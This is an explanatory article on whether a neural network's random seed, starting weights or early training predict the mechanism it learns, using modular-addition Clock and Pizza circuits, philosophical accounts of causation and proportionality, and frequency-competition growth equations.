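# Whether initial weights and early training predict which mechanism a neural network will learn

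## Random seeds, starting weights and learned mechanisms

A neural network's weights usually start as random numbers. Two training runs that differ only in those numbers can produce networks that score equally well but compute their answers differently, and these networks sometimes give different answers on inputs unlike the training data. Researchers want to know whether measurements of the starting weights or of early training can predict which computation a network will learn.

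A neural network turns one list of numbers into another by multiplying, adding and applying simple non-linear functions, layer after layer. Each unit that does this is called a neuron. The numbers it multiplies by are called weights, and training changes only these. A network of 512 neurons that adds whole numbers can have about 24,000 weights, while a language model has hundreds of millions or many billions. The last layer produces a score, called a logit, for each possible answer, and the network's answer is the one with the highest logit.

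Training proceeds in small steps. The software runs a batch of examples through the network and computes the loss, a number that is large when the outputs are far from the right answers. It then computes the gradient, which gives, for each weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight grew. A gradient step moves every weight slightly the other way:

new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient

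The learning rate is a small constant such as 0.0001. (Most current optimizers also rescale the gradient separately for each weight, but the idea is the same.) A run is one complete training of one network, often many thousands of such steps. A checkpoint is a copy of the network saved at some step, which lets researchers examine the network partway through training as well as at the end. The recipe is everything that stays the same across the runs being compared: architecture, data, optimizer and settings.

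### What a seed fixes, and what it may not

Before the first gradient step, software draws the network's starting weights (the initialization) at random, typically from a distribution centred on zero. If the weights were all equal, the neurons would start out identical, receive identical gradients and stay identical. A random number generator is a fixed procedure that turns one number, the seed, into a long sequence that looks random, so the same seed always gives the same sequence.

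Other parts of a training run also use random numbers. Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, list the usual ones. The software shuffles the training examples, which sets the data order. It may also alter each example at random, for instance by flipping an image, to get more use from the same data. And it may apply dropout, which switches off a random selection of neurons at each step. One seed can control all of these, but separate seeds let a researcher vary the starting weights while keeping the data order fixed. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, used separate seeds for starting weights, data order and image alterations. With all three fixed, every run produced the same network.

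A seed alone can't guarantee that exact repetition. Computers round nearly every sum they compute, so the order of addition can change the result. On a machine that keeps three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 comes to 100, because each small addition rounds away, while 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) comes to 101. A graphics processor splits a long sum across thousands of parallel lanes, and the order in which it combines the pieces can change from one execution to the next. Summers and Dinneen found that this hardware nondeterminism changed the output of a single operation by 0.003%. A seed can't control it, and in the library they tested, a programmer can only turn it off, which reduces speed by about 15%.

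PyTorch's *Reproducibility* (2026), a documentation page for a widely used software library, does not guarantee identical results across releases or platforms, even with identical seeds. Rounding is only one of the causes. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, note that an ordinary processor, an NVIDIA graphics chip and an Apple one draw three different random sequences from the same seed, and that conventional data loading gives a different data order when the number of machines changes. To remove these differences, they forced one order of summation everywhere, computed each random number directly from the seed and its position in the sequence, and defined the data order without reference to the hardware. They trained a language model of 1.6 billion weights this way, and anyone can replay any step of its training on different hardware and get the same bits. Few runs meet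 that standard. In most studies, "the same seed" means the same starting weights and data order on the same kind of machine, with some rounding noise left over unless the researchers switched on a deterministic mode.

### Modular addition and its circles

A mechanism is the internal computation that produces a trained network's outputs, while behaviour is the outputs themselves. To tell the two apart, researchers need a task simple enough that they can work out what the trained network computes internally. They most often use modular addition, which means adding two whole numbers and keeping the remainder after division by a fixed number p. With p = 12, this is clock arithmetic. With p = 23, 20 + 9 gives 6, because 29 is 6 more than 23.

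Networks trained on this task commonly place the numbers around a circle. There are several ways to do so, one for each frequency k, which puts the number n at the point

(cos 2πkn/p, sin 2πkn/p).

At frequency 1, the numbers go round the circle in their usual order, each 1/23 of a turn after the one before it. At frequency 3, each step is 3/23 of a turn, so the sequence goes round the circle three times before it closes. The number 5 is then 15/23 of a turn round, and 9 is 27/23 round, which is one full turn plus 4/23. These two angles add to 19/23, which is the position of 14, since 14 × 3 = 42 is 19 more than 23. Adding angles this way works for every pair of numbers and every frequency. For p = 23 there are (p−1)/2 = 11 distinct frequencies, because k and 23 − k give mirror images of the same circle.

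*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) described two ways a network can add angles using only multiplications, additions and its non-linear functions. The Clock algorithm multiplies the coordinates of the two points to get the point at the sum of their angles, and reads the answer from that point. The Pizza algorithm averages the two points and works out the answer from the direction of the line on which their midpoint lies.

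The Clock and Pizza mechanisms produce different logits. For inputs a and b, the Clock gives a candidate answer c the score cos(2πk(a+b−c)/p), which is greatest when c is the right answer. The Pizza score is the same quantity multiplied by |cos(πk(a−b)/p)|, the distance of the midpoint from the centre of the circle. When a and b lie on nearly opposite sides, the midpoint is near the centre and the score is close to zero. In the example above, the numbers 5 and 9 are 11/23 of a turn apart at frequency 3, so the extra factor is only 0.07. At frequency 1 it is 0.85, so a Pizza network that uses both circles can still get the sum right. Zhong and colleagues saw this dependence on several circles in a network with p = 59. Their Pizza network answered 32.8% of questions correctly with a single circle left intact and 91.4% with three. Their Clock network answered every question correctly with three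 circles.

Both networks, left whole, have perfect accuracy. Nobody could tell them apart by marking their answers.

### Type, variant and placement

"A different mechanism" can mean a difference in type, variant or placement. The type is the algorithm the network learns, such as Clock or Pizza. The variant is the version of that algorithm. For example, one Clock network might use frequencies 3, 5 and 8, and another 1, 7 and 10. The placement is which neurons implement the algorithm or, in a transformer (the architecture behind language models), which attention heads do. Attention heads are the components that set how much each word or word-piece draws on others.

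A property that predicts one level need not predict another. What mostly separated Clock from Pizza for Zhong and colleagues was a setting they called the attention rate, which runs from 0, where every head attends equally to everything, to 1, where the network learns its own attention. Low rates favoured Pizza and high rates Clock, with the boundary moving up as networks got wider. Someone who knows the attention rate can therefore make a good guess at the type, and still has no idea which frequencies the network will use. (The attention rate also belongs to the recipe, so this result says little about what the seed does to the type.)

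Networks trained from different seeds can learn different variants of the same algorithm. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, trained small networks to combine the elements of various mathematical groups, a task that includes modular addition. All the networks they analyzed used one general algorithm, of which the Clock is a special case. But the algorithm can use different building blocks, which for modular addition are the frequencies, and the choice of blocks varied between seeds even with identical data and architecture. The number of blocks also varied across 50 seeds on the permutations of five objects. Some blocks appeared much more often than others, so the choice was not uniformly random. Chughtai and colleagues raised the possibility that researchers might be able to predict the learned features from the starting weights.

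In other networks, the variant is the same in every run and only its placement among the neurons changes. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, trained networks of 512 neurons with p = 23. Each neuron settled on a single frequency after a competition among frequencies that began in its starting weights. Together, the neurons covered all 11 frequencies. The network as a whole therefore uses the same frequencies in every run, but the frequency a given neuron carries can vary.

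Swapping two neurons in a layer, together with their connections, doesn't change what the network computes. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, notes that an attention head's position within its layer is likewise arbitrary in a standard transformer. The layer a head occupies matters more, and it also varies between seeds. Trott followed heads that attend to the immediately preceding token (a word or piece of a word) in Pythia, a family of small language models with nine public seeds at each of the four sizes studied. Such heads appeared at around training step 1,000 in every seed, but in the smallest model they ended up in layer 3 for some seeds and layer 4 for others. The training recipe alone can therefore be used to predict roughly when these heads will form, but not reliably which layer they will occupy.

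Different seeds can also change the attention patterns that heads learn, not just where the heads sit within a layer. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers up to 50 times per architecture and compared each head with its best match anywhere in the same layer of every other run. In the first layer of an eight-layer model, the matches had a similarity of essentially 1.0, but by the fifth layer the average had dropped to about 0.70. Rearranging the heads within a layer cannot explain that drop, because the comparison already allows for it. The measure covers only attention patterns, so it shows that heads attend differently but not whether the model as a whole runs a different algorithm.

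Researchers disagree about whether Clock and Pizza are separate types of mechanism or variants of one type. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, trained 703 networks of each of four architectures, including the two that supposedly yield Clock and Pizza. They looked at how whole groups of neurons with the same frequency arrange the inputs. In the first layer after attention, both architectures produced the same flat disc, the shape that the Pizza algorithm requires, and so did the Clock network that Zhong and colleagues had published. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but does not arise in practice. Their results are strong evidence about the geometry of an early layer, and they undercut the idea that the two published networks use unrelated algorithms. The networks still differ, since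 the logits of one depend heavily on the distance between a and b and those of the other much less.

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, had already proposed a way to reconcile the findings. They argue that Clock and Pizza circuits are low-level implementations of one abstract algorithm, in which each frequency narrows down the possible answers and the combination singles out the right one. Similarly, programmers can write the same search procedure with a queue or a linked list, and the compiled code will look quite different. This makes Clock and Pizza two variants of one type. Describing them as separate types is not wrong either, so researchers looking for a predictor need to choose a level of detail beforehand, or what they are predicting will shift.

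### Evidence that seeds lead to distinct outcomes

Predicting outcomes is more worthwhile if they split into separate groups than if they scatter slightly around an average. The clearest evidence that they can split comes from *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2026, first released in 2025). Zhao, Qin and colleagues trained small transformers on ordinary (not modular) addition of long numbers, with the digits of the answer reversed, using 200 seeds for each model size. The training examples had at most 35 digits and the test examples had 40, so the test measured out-of-distribution generalization, meaning performance on a kind of input absent from training.

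At many sizes the runs fell into two clusters, one that handled the longer numbers well and one that did badly. The smallest models all failed. The two clusters appeared abruptly once models had three layers, or two attention heads per layer, and the share of successful runs then grew gradually with size. Someone who trained only one model at each size could easily mistake this gradual increase in the chance of success for a sudden jump in ability.

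Zhao and colleagues found the clusters under two ways of scoring the runs. The first counted an answer as right only if every digit was right. This exaggerates small differences, so it might have produced the clusters by itself. If errors are independent, a network with 99% accuracy on each digit gets about 67% of 40-digit strings entirely right, and one with 95% accuracy gets about 13%. They therefore also scored each run by a continuous measure, the loss on the worst digit of each answer, averaged over the test examples. They chose the worst digit because errors are rare, and an average over all the digits would have hidden them.

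Training a large language model 200 times is too expensive for nearly everyone, so for a more realistic test the researchers started with a trained one, the half-billion-weight Qwen2.5-0.5B. They made 80 copies, replaced the weights of each copy's last attention layer and output head with new random values, and trained the copies further on a mixture of news text and multiple-choice questions. When questions made up 5% of the mixture, most copies scored near zero on a multiple-choice exam because they did not produce answers in the required format. With more than 20% questions, all 80 copies scored about 25%, the score expected from guessing, or better. At 10%, the copies split into one cluster near zero and another at 25% or more. Their loss on the multiple-choice questions also split, and Hartigan's dip test, a statistical check for more than one peak, rejected a single cluster (p < 0.001).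 Their ordinary language-modelling loss had only one smooth peak, so the failed copies were not just worse models overall. Because the experiment re-randomized only the top of the network, it does not show how the starting weights affect a full training run.

All of these are differences in behaviour. Two networks that give different outputs for the same input must differ somewhere inside, but one could be carrying out the same algorithm less precisely than the other. Two clusters with few runs between them make it more likely that the networks learned different algorithms. They do not prove it, because a small internal difference near some threshold could also tip a network from success to failure.

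Another experiment by Zhao and colleagues supports the inference more strongly. They trained models to turn English statements into questions, using examples that fit two rules equally well. One rule moves the first auxiliary verb to the front, and the other moves the main auxiliary. The rules give different results for "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", where the first auxiliary is "doesn't" and the main one is "does". On test sentences like this one, most six-layer models scored 100% and some scored 0%. A model that is wrong every time is probably following the other rule, since a poorly trained one would sometimes be right. The test shows which rule fits the outputs, but finding out how the network carries out that rule would require examining its weights and activations.

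### What counts as a prediction

Here, a predictor is a rule for forecasting the outcome of a run from something measured in the starting weights or early in training. It has to pass two tests.

A useful forecast must beat the base rate, the share of all runs that show the outcome. Zhao and colleagues also trained models to count upward from one number to another, and at one size about 25% of the runs failed on longer sequences. Someone who predicted success for every run would be right about 75% of the time, so a method with 75% accuracy would add nothing. The same accuracy would be remarkable for predicting the frequency of a given neuron in He and colleagues' network, where the 11 frequencies are equally likely by symmetry and a blind guess is right one time in 11.

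The forecast must also succeed on seeds that played no part in building it. That network has 23,552 weights. Suppose a researcher trains it ten times, notes which runs show some outcome, and looks for a starting weight that is positive in exactly those runs and negative in the rest. Any one weight has a 1 in 1,024 chance of fitting by luck, so about 23 will fit even if the starting weights have no influence on the outcome. To check whether a match is real, the researcher must write the rule down and then test it on new networks trained from new seeds.

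## Why naming the seed explains little

Suppose that one neuron in He and colleagues' network for addition modulo 23 learns frequency 3 when the seed is 42 and frequency 8 when the seed is 41, with everything else identical. It is then true that the neuron learned frequency 3 because the seed was 42, but this explanation is almost useless for predicting what will happen with seed 43.

### The seed as a cause

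In the philosopher James Woodward's interventionist account, a cause is something one could change in order to change something else. In *Downward Causation and Levels*, Woodward states this idea for variables, which are quantities that can take different values. X causes Y when some possible intervention on X regularly changes Y. "Regularly" means that, within some range of background circumstances, setting X to a given value always leads to the same value of Y, or to the same probabilities for its values.

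The seed is a cause of the outcome by this definition. If a researcher changes only the seed, from 41 to 42, the neuron ends up on a different frequency. Running the training again with 41 gives frequency 8 again, rounding noise aside.

Seed numbers have no meaningful order. Someone who has seen results at learning rates of 0.0001 and 0.0003 can make a sensible guess about 0.0002. But a good random number generator produces unrelated sequences from seeds 41 and 42, so the seeds next to 42 are no more likely than any others to give frequency 3. After a thousand runs with other seeds, a researcher knows how often each frequency occurs but nothing more about seed 42.

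The seed 42 gives different starting weights in networks of different sizes, even though the generator produces the same numbers in the same order. If software fills a table of weights row by row, with 512 to a row, the second row starts with the 513th number. With 513 to a row, it starts with the 514th, and each later row is shifted further, so nearly every connection gets a different number.

### Too much detail

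Philosophers call a cause proportional when it contains enough detail to account for its effect and no more. Yablo introduced the idea in a 1992 article, "Mental Causation". *Proportionality* (2021), a blog post, retells one of the examples. A pigeon called Sophie has learned to peck at red targets and no others. She sees a scarlet target and pecks. It is better to say she pecked because the target was red than because it was scarlet, since she would have pecked at any other shade of red too.

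The exact definition of proportionality uses a relation called screening off. In *Superproportionality and Mind-Body Relations*, Yablo says that one candidate cause screens off another from an effect if the effect would still have occurred had the first been present without the second. Red screens off scarlet, because Sophie would also have pecked at a crimson target. According to *Proportionality in Causation, Part I*, a survey of the theories, a cause is proportional if and only if it screens off every more specific version of itself and no more general version screens it off.

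Suppose, for illustration, that a neuron always ends up on whichever frequency was strongest in its starting weights. Then "frequency 3 began strongest" corresponds to red, and the full list of 23,552 starting weights corresponds to scarlet. Changing one weight in the sixth decimal place would give a different list, but frequency 3 would almost certainly still be strongest, so the neuron would still end up on it.

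The seed is a less tidy case because it produces the weights and isn't a more specific version of the summary. The starting weights screen it off, since loading the same weights from a file, with the same data order, would have led to the same network. But Yablo warns against rejecting a cause for this reason. Later links in a causal chain usually screen off earlier ones, so such a rule would leave only causes that are simultaneous with their effects. The problem with the seed is that, with the recipe and software fixed, "seed 42" is shorthand for the whole list of weights. It has all of the list's excess detail, and nobody can see that detail by looking at the number.

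*Proportionality in Causation, Part I* also describes Woodward's version of proportionality, which makes the excess detail easier to identify. The link between a cause variable and an effect variable should be exhaustive (it covers all the relevant situations), accurate (it is right about them) and parsimonious (different values of the cause give different values of the effect). If a platform collapses under any weight above 1,000 kg, the variable "over 1,000 kg or not" meets all three conditions. The exact weight in kilograms is exhaustive and accurate but not parsimonious, because 1,200 kg and 1,600 kg have the same result. "Exactly 1,600 kg or not" is inaccurate, because many other weights also make the platform collapse.

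Seeds fail as explanations in the same two ways. A table of the neuron's frequency for every seed from 0 to 999,999 would be accurate, but it would list about 91,000 seeds for each of the 11 equally likely frequencies. Predicting frequency 3 only for seed 42 would be inaccurate, because about one in 11 of the other seeds also gives frequency 3.

Woodward has since dropped the demand for parsimony. Without it, the complete list of weights does as well as any summary. *Proportionality in Causation, Part II*, the companion survey, reports Woodward's response to a similar worry about physics. He says that explanations in terms of every particle may satisfy the criterion best but are never available in practice, because nobody knows the exact physical configuration. That response doesn't apply to neural networks, whose exact configuration is stored in a file. If a summary of the weights explains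 better than the whole list, it must be for another reason, most obviously that a summary can apply to a run nobody has done yet.

Proportionality can also favour causes that are too general. The statement "the seed was 42, or 57, or 103", extended to include every seed that gave frequency 3, is exhaustive, accurate and parsimonious. It is also worthless, because nobody can write it down without first doing all the runs. *Part II* discusses the same problem for Sophie, who might also peck if someone fed her, tickled her chin or electrically stimulated her cerebellum. Taken literally, the criterion implies that a statement joining all of these with "or" is better than "the target was red". Yablo suggests trading proportionality off against naturalness, which is roughly how far a description follows real divisions in the world. Naturalness is hard to define. A more practical remedy for seeds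 is to require that a researcher can check for the feature before knowing how the run ends.

### Stability and specificity

A causal relation is stable if it continues to hold when background conditions change. Blanchard, Vasilyeva and Lombrozo (2017), in *Stability, breadth and guidance*, note that much recent work on explanation values stability. Woodward (2006), in *Sensitive and Insensitive Causation*, observed that people tend to regard highly sensitive, or unstable, causal claims as defective or at least non-standard. The blog post *Woodward on Invariance across Background Conditions* gives the example of a racist society that denies schooling to people with dark skin. Genes for dark skin lead to illiteracy there, but they would not if the schools admitted everyone.

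The link between seed 42 and frequency 3 is very unstable, since a different chip, a new software release or one extra neuron can break it. The full list of initial weights is a more stable explanation because anyone can copy it to another machine, but it doesn't apply to a network with even one more neuron, because the list is then the wrong length. "Frequency 3 began strongest in this neuron" makes sense at any width, so it could hold more widely, though experiments would have to test that.

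Specificity has two meanings, and the seed is highly specific in the first, which concerns control. A radio dial is more specific than an on/off switch because its many positions select many different stations. *Measuring Causal Specificity* (Griffiths, Pocheville and colleagues, 2015) proposes measuring this with information theory. A natural measure is how many bits knowing the cause provides about the effect, where one bit is the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question. A choice among 11 equally likely frequencies holds log₂ 11, or about 3.46, bits. If training is exactly repeatable, the seed determines the frequency and so provides all 3.46 bits, the most any cause could. The paper also shows that specificity isn't well defined without a probability distribution over the cause's values. In a laboratory that uses only seeds 0, 1 and 2, for example, the seed can provide at most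 log₂ 3, or about 1.58, bits.

The second meaning is that a cause has one effect, or only a few. The seed fits this meaning poorly, because changing it redraws every starting weight, and with them the frequencies of all 512 neurons. If the same seed also controls the data order, that changes too. John Locke's example of pounding an almond has the same problem. Pounding changes the almond's colour, but it changes so much else that it would be a poor way to study the effects of colour.

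The criteria can therefore favor different explanations. The seed gives perfect control over the outcome, but only while everything else stays fixed. A summary of the starting weights might provide only 2 of the 3.46 bits and still be the better explanation, because a researcher can use it on a new seed. The seed is more useful to someone who just wants the same network again, because seed 42 and the recipe will reproduce it, while the summary only narrows the possibilities to a large family of networks.

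### Whether the seed and recipe leave anything to explain

A critic could object that the seed and the recipe already explain the finished network. In a fully repeatable run like OPEN-1B's, they determine every bit of it, and a complete derivation seems to count as an explanation if anything does. On this view, people want a summary as well only for convenience, and a being with unlimited computing power would not need one.

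The derivation is complete, but it doesn't separate what made a difference from what didn't. If we add the premise that it rained in Lisbon on the day of the run, frequency 3 still follows, though nobody would call the rain part of the explanation. *Proportionality in Causation, Part II* cites Hilary Putnam's example of a square peg that won't go into a round hole. A description of every particle in the peg and the board entails that the peg won't fit, but it leaves out the fact that a peg of the same shape and size wouldn't have fit even if its particles were arranged quite differently. Similarly, replaying seed 42 produces frequency 3 again without showing which of the 23,552 weights could have been different without changing the result.

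The critic can reasonably reply that researchers can rerun the training with changes. If they alter one weight and train again, they can see whether that weight mattered, and experiments of this kind are how they find out what made the difference. But each rerun tests only one change, and the explanation is the pattern across many reruns. There may be no pattern simpler than the training process itself. In that case the critic is right in practice about that network, and the seed and training recipe are the best explanation anyone can offer.

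### Training history and present structure

The seed marks the start of a network's training history, and researchers disagree about how much of that history they need to explain the network. In *Interpretability Creationism* (The Gradient, 2023), Naomi Saphra, who studies how language models change during training, argues that explanations based only on the finished network are often just pleasing stories. She gives the example of birds that raise cuckoo chicks. Europeans thought for centuries that these birds were generous hosts, and without the cuckoo's evolutionary history it would have been hard to see that they were being tricked. A trained network can likewise contain structures that, like the human tailbone, were useful earlier but no longer are, or structures that were only ever side effects.

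In the Quanta Magazine interview *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves* (2025), Saphra gives the example of neurons in image classifiers that respond strongly to only one class of picture, such as cats. The presence of these neurons doesn't show that the network needs them, because performance improved when researchers stopped them from forming during training.

Saphra's own research includes an example closer to the question of seeds. Her co-authors trained text classifiers repeatedly with different seeds and found that the finished models fell into distinct clusters, which generalized differently. They suspected that runs were getting trapped in separate regions of the loss surface (the loss as a function of the weights). But one cluster might instead have been an earlier stage that slower runs had not left, and the final weights alone could not distinguish the two explanations. So the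 team looked at several checkpoints. Models near the centre of either cluster became more strongly connected to it as training went on, which supports the idea of trapping, although some other models moved to the better cluster.

Many researchers explain networks without referring to their training history, and for some purposes they are right to. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) describes the study of networks' internals as seeking to explain their behaviour by uncovering the underlying causal mechanisms. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, ask for explanations that are causal, mechanistic and falsifiable, and a researcher can produce these by studying only the finished network. Once training stops, its history affects the network's outputs only through the final weights, so a network with the same weights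 typed in by hand would give the same outputs. Zhong and colleagues' formula for the Pizza score explains why a network with a single circle fails on numbers that lie nearly opposite each other, and including the seed would not improve the explanation.

In her essay in The Gradient, Saphra accepts that some claims need only the finished model, just as people could tell that eyes see and hearts pump blood without knowing about evolution. She also accepts that watching a network train is not enough to establish a cause, and she says in Quanta Magazine that early events sometimes turn out not to matter when one would expect them to. Her case for studying training history is strongest for explaining why one run ended differently from another or predicting what the next run will do. The structure of a finished network is not enough for either, and the next run has no finished network to examine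 yet.

### Four tests for a better answer

A feature of the starting weights or of early training explains more than the seed does if it passes four tests:

1. A researcher can measure the feature without knowing the outcome.
2. Seeds that share the feature tend to share the outcome.
3. Setting the feature by hand changes the outcome.
4. The relation still holds under modest changes of recipe.

The first test excludes "42, or 57, or 103" and every other list compiled after the fact.

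The second is a looser form of a condition that Woodward illustrates with a gas. Many arrangements of molecules have the same temperature, and once the temperature is fixed, the differences among them have almost no effect on the pressure. Similarly, if the strongest initial frequency were a perfect summary of the starting weights, the remaining differences among starting points where frequency 3 began strongest would not affect which frequency the neuron ends up on. Real summaries will fall short of this, but they should at least predict the outcome better than the base rate does.

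The third test is needed because a feature can pass the second by accompanying an outcome without causing it. The third test takes some care, since doubling the frequency-3 part of a neuron's weights also makes the weights larger overall, and this extra size, rather than frequency 3, might change the result. Woodward calls a manipulation ambiguous if its effect depends on how one carries it out. A researcher can guard against this by setting the feature in several ways, for example by strengthening frequency 3 in one set of runs and weakening the other frequencies in another.

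The fourth test depends on how large a change can be and still count as modest. A somewhat wider network, a new data order or a slightly different learning rate would all qualify. Researchers should choose the changes before they see the results, because otherwise they can dismiss any change that breaks the relation as too large.

The seed passes the first test, because the researcher chooses it before the run, and it also passes the third. The second test can't properly be applied, because repeating the run with seed 42 produces the same network. The seed fails the fourth test when the network's width changes. "Frequency 3 began strongest" also passes the first test, because it can be calculated from the starting weights, but experiments are needed to determine whether it passes the other three.

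## How starting weights decide which frequencies a network uses

Modular addition is the task where researchers have come closest to explaining a training run by its starting weights. They can measure a few numbers before training, calculate how training will change them, and alter one to see whether the outcome changes. The frequency a neuron ends up on depends on how strong each frequency is at the start and on how the neuron's input and output weights line up. The earlier illustration, in which the strongest starting frequency always wins, left out this alignment.

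### Splitting a neuron's weights into waves

In the network that He and colleagues trained to add modulo 23, each of the 512 neurons has 23 input weights, one for each number from 0 to 22, and 23 output weights, one for each possible answer. For inputs a and b, the neuron adds its input weight for a to its input weight for b and applies a non-linear function to the total. It then multiplies the result by each of its output weights. The logit for each answer is the sum of the products for that answer over all the neurons.

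Plotted in order, the 23 random input weights of a neuron make a jagged line. Any such line is the sum of a constant and 11 waves, one for each frequency k:

α cos(2πkj/p + φ)

Here j is the number the weight belongs to, the magnitude α is the height of the wave, and the phase φ is how far it is shifted along. The Fourier transform gives both. Multiplying each input weight by cos(2πkj/p), adding the 23 products and scaling the total by 2/p gives α cos φ. The same sum with sines gives −α sin φ, and these two values determine α and φ. The output weights split in the same way into waves with magnitude β and phase ψ. No information is lost, because one constant, 11 magnitudes and 11 phases again make 23 numbers.

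Each neuron therefore has two magnitudes and two phases at every frequency. The phases affect its early growth only through the combination D = 2φ − ψ. The 2 is easiest to understand when the non-linear function is squaring. If the input weights are a single wave, the total for a and b is

2α cos(πk(a−b)/p) cos(πk(a+b)/p + φ).

Squaring a cosine doubles its angle, so the squared total contains a wave in a + b with phase 2φ. The output weights are a wave in the candidate answer c with phase ψ. When ψ equals 2φ, the product of these waves contains the Clock's score, cos(2πk(a+b−c)/p), so the neuron raises the right answer's score. When ψ differs from 2φ by half a turn, the neuron lowers that score instead.

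The phase misalignment is the shorter distance around the circle from D to zero. With D between 0 and 2π, it is the smaller of D and 2π − D, so it ranges from 0, where the waves reinforce each other, to π, where they oppose each other. ψ is random at the start, but after training it was almost exactly 2φ in all of He and colleagues' neurons.

### The growth equations

To find out how training gets from random phases to aligned ones, He and colleagues analysed a simplified version of the network. It squares the total in each neuron, starts from very small weights, trains on all 529 sums at once, and takes steps so small that training becomes a continuous process, called gradient flow. The magnitudes and the phase difference of one frequency in one neuron then change as follows:

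dα/dt ≈ 2pαβ cos D

dβ/dt ≈ pα² cos D

dD/dt ≈ −p(4β + α²/β) sin D

(The main text of the paper prints a minus sign inside the last bracket and "max" in the definition of misalignment. The appendix derives the plus sign, which also follows from the separate equations for φ and ψ, and it defines misalignment with "min".)

According to the first equation, the input wave grows faster when either wave is already large. β appears because a change in an input weight affects the logits only through the output weights, and α appears because the slope of x² is proportional to x. In the second equation, the output wave grows in proportion to the neuron's output, which is proportional to α². Both equations contain cos D, which is positive for misalignments below a quarter turn (π/2, or about 1.57) and negative above it. A frequency that starts more than a quarter turn out of alignment therefore shrinks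 at first.

The third equation describes how the phases turn. The minus sign and sin D push D towards zero by the shorter route. The bracket sets the speed. Its 4β term comes from the input phase turning, and its α²/β term comes from the output phase turning the opposite way. If D started at exactly half a turn, it would stay there because sin π = 0, but the probability of random weights starting at that point is zero.

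In these equations, better alignment makes the waves grow faster, and larger waves align faster. The paper by He and colleagues also found that α²β sin D stays constant throughout, so sin D is inversely proportional to α²β. If α and β start out equal, for example, sin D has fallen to one fourteenth of its starting value by the time β has doubled.

The equations for each frequency in a neuron include no other frequency or neuron. While the weights are small, the network gives every answer nearly the same probability, so the gradient for one neuron hardly depends on the others. Within a neuron, waves of different frequencies are orthogonal (the products of their values add up to zero), so they do not affect each other either. Each frequency therefore grows independently, and the first to get large wins the "competition".

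He and colleagues prove that if all the frequencies in a neuron start with the same magnitudes, the one with the smallest misalignment comes to dominate. Throughout training, frequencies that started better aligned have larger output waves. With high probability, the best-aligned frequency becomes dominant within a time proportional to log p divided by the product of p and the starting magnitude. Halving the starting weights therefore roughly doubles this time but does not change which frequency dominates.

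### Two frequencies in one neuron

Suppose p = 23 and two frequencies in a neuron both start with α = β = 0.02, one with a misalignment of 0.2 and the other with 1.2. The first equation gives the input waves' growth rates, shown in the first row of the table. The rate is 2 × 23 × 0.02 × 0.02 × cos 0.2, or about 0.0180, for the first frequency, and about 0.0067 for the second, where cos 1.2 replaces cos 0.2. The better-aligned input wave therefore grows 2.7 times as fast.

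| | Misalignment 0.2 | Misalignment 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Initial growth of α per unit time | 0.0180 | 0.0067 |
| Initial growth of β per unit time | 0.0090 | 0.0033 |
| Initial change in misalignment per unit time | −0.46 | −2.14 |
| β at time 1.25 | 0.20 | 0.086 |

The badly aligned frequency turns much faster, and by time 1.25 its misalignment is down to about 0.006. From then on it grows by practically the same rule as its rival, but it never catches up. Growth depends on the square of a wave's size, so whichever wave is ahead pulls further ahead. If the equations held indefinitely, the first frequency would become infinite at time 1.36 and the second at 1.51. (In a real network the small-weight approximation fails well before that.)

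A frequency with a misalignment of 1.94, which is π − 1.2, shrinks at first. It starts to grow again once its misalignment falls below a quarter turn (π/2), and when it is back to its original size, its misalignment is exactly 1.2. From then on it follows the same course as the second frequency in the table, but later.

The example is more lopsided than most real cases. If 11 misalignments are drawn uniformly at random between 0 and π, the smallest averages 0.26 and the next smallest 0.52.

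Equal starting magnitudes are also unrealistic, and this matters more. In these equations, multiplying both magnitudes of a frequency by some factor makes everything happen faster by that factor. The frequency with misalignment 1.2 would therefore catch up if its waves started only about 11% larger, since 1.51/1.36 is about 1.11. Even a frequency misaligned by a full quarter turn takes only about a fifth longer than a perfectly aligned one. But in weights drawn independently at random, the magnitudes vary across frequencies with a standard deviation of roughly half the average.

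For ordinary starting weights, predicting that the frequency with the smallest misalignment will win would often be wrong. Among frequencies that start within a quarter turn of alignment, initial strength probably matters more than misalignment. A researcher can still use the equations to make a forecast by measuring α, β and D for each of the 11 frequencies, running the three equations forward for each, and seeing which frequency gets large first.

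### How well the equations describe real training

The plots in He and colleagues' paper agree with this account. One tracks all the frequencies of a single neuron from a fully random start, and the frequency that comes to dominate began with a comparatively large magnitude and a small misalignment. Another shows the magnitude reached after a fixed amount of training for many combinations of starting magnitude and misalignment. The final magnitude is higher when the starting magnitude is larger and the misalignment is smaller. Counting correct forecasts over many neurons and new seeds would test more directly whether the rule beats the base rate of one in 11.

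The main experiments also differ from the theory in using AdamW, a standard optimizer that rescales each weight's gradient, and the ReLU function, which leaves positive totals unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Squaring works badly in practice because the neurons that happen to start well aligned grow so fast that they dominate the output, and the rest never develop properly.

There are still good reasons to think the analysis carries over to ReLU. When He and colleagues replaced ReLU with squaring in a trained network, its accuracy stayed at 100%. When they replaced it with the cube, accuracy fell to 3.6%, slightly below the 4.3% expected from guessing. The trained network therefore depends on the part of ReLU that, like the square, responds the same way to a total and its negative. The researchers also started ReLU neurons on a single frequency, and the neurons mostly stayed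 on it. Small amounts leaked into multiples of that frequency, so frequencies in a ReLU network are not quite independent of one another. In theory, the leakage into the r-th multiple is about 1/r² of the main wave.

Frequencies also compete when the network trains on only part of the data. When He and colleagues trained on 75% of the sums and added weight decay (which shrinks every weight a little at each step), the network first memorized its training examples. By the end of that stage, around step 2,200, each neuron already had a leading frequency mixed with noise at the others. Weight decay then removed the noise and left the leading frequency, and the network answered new sums correctly only after that.

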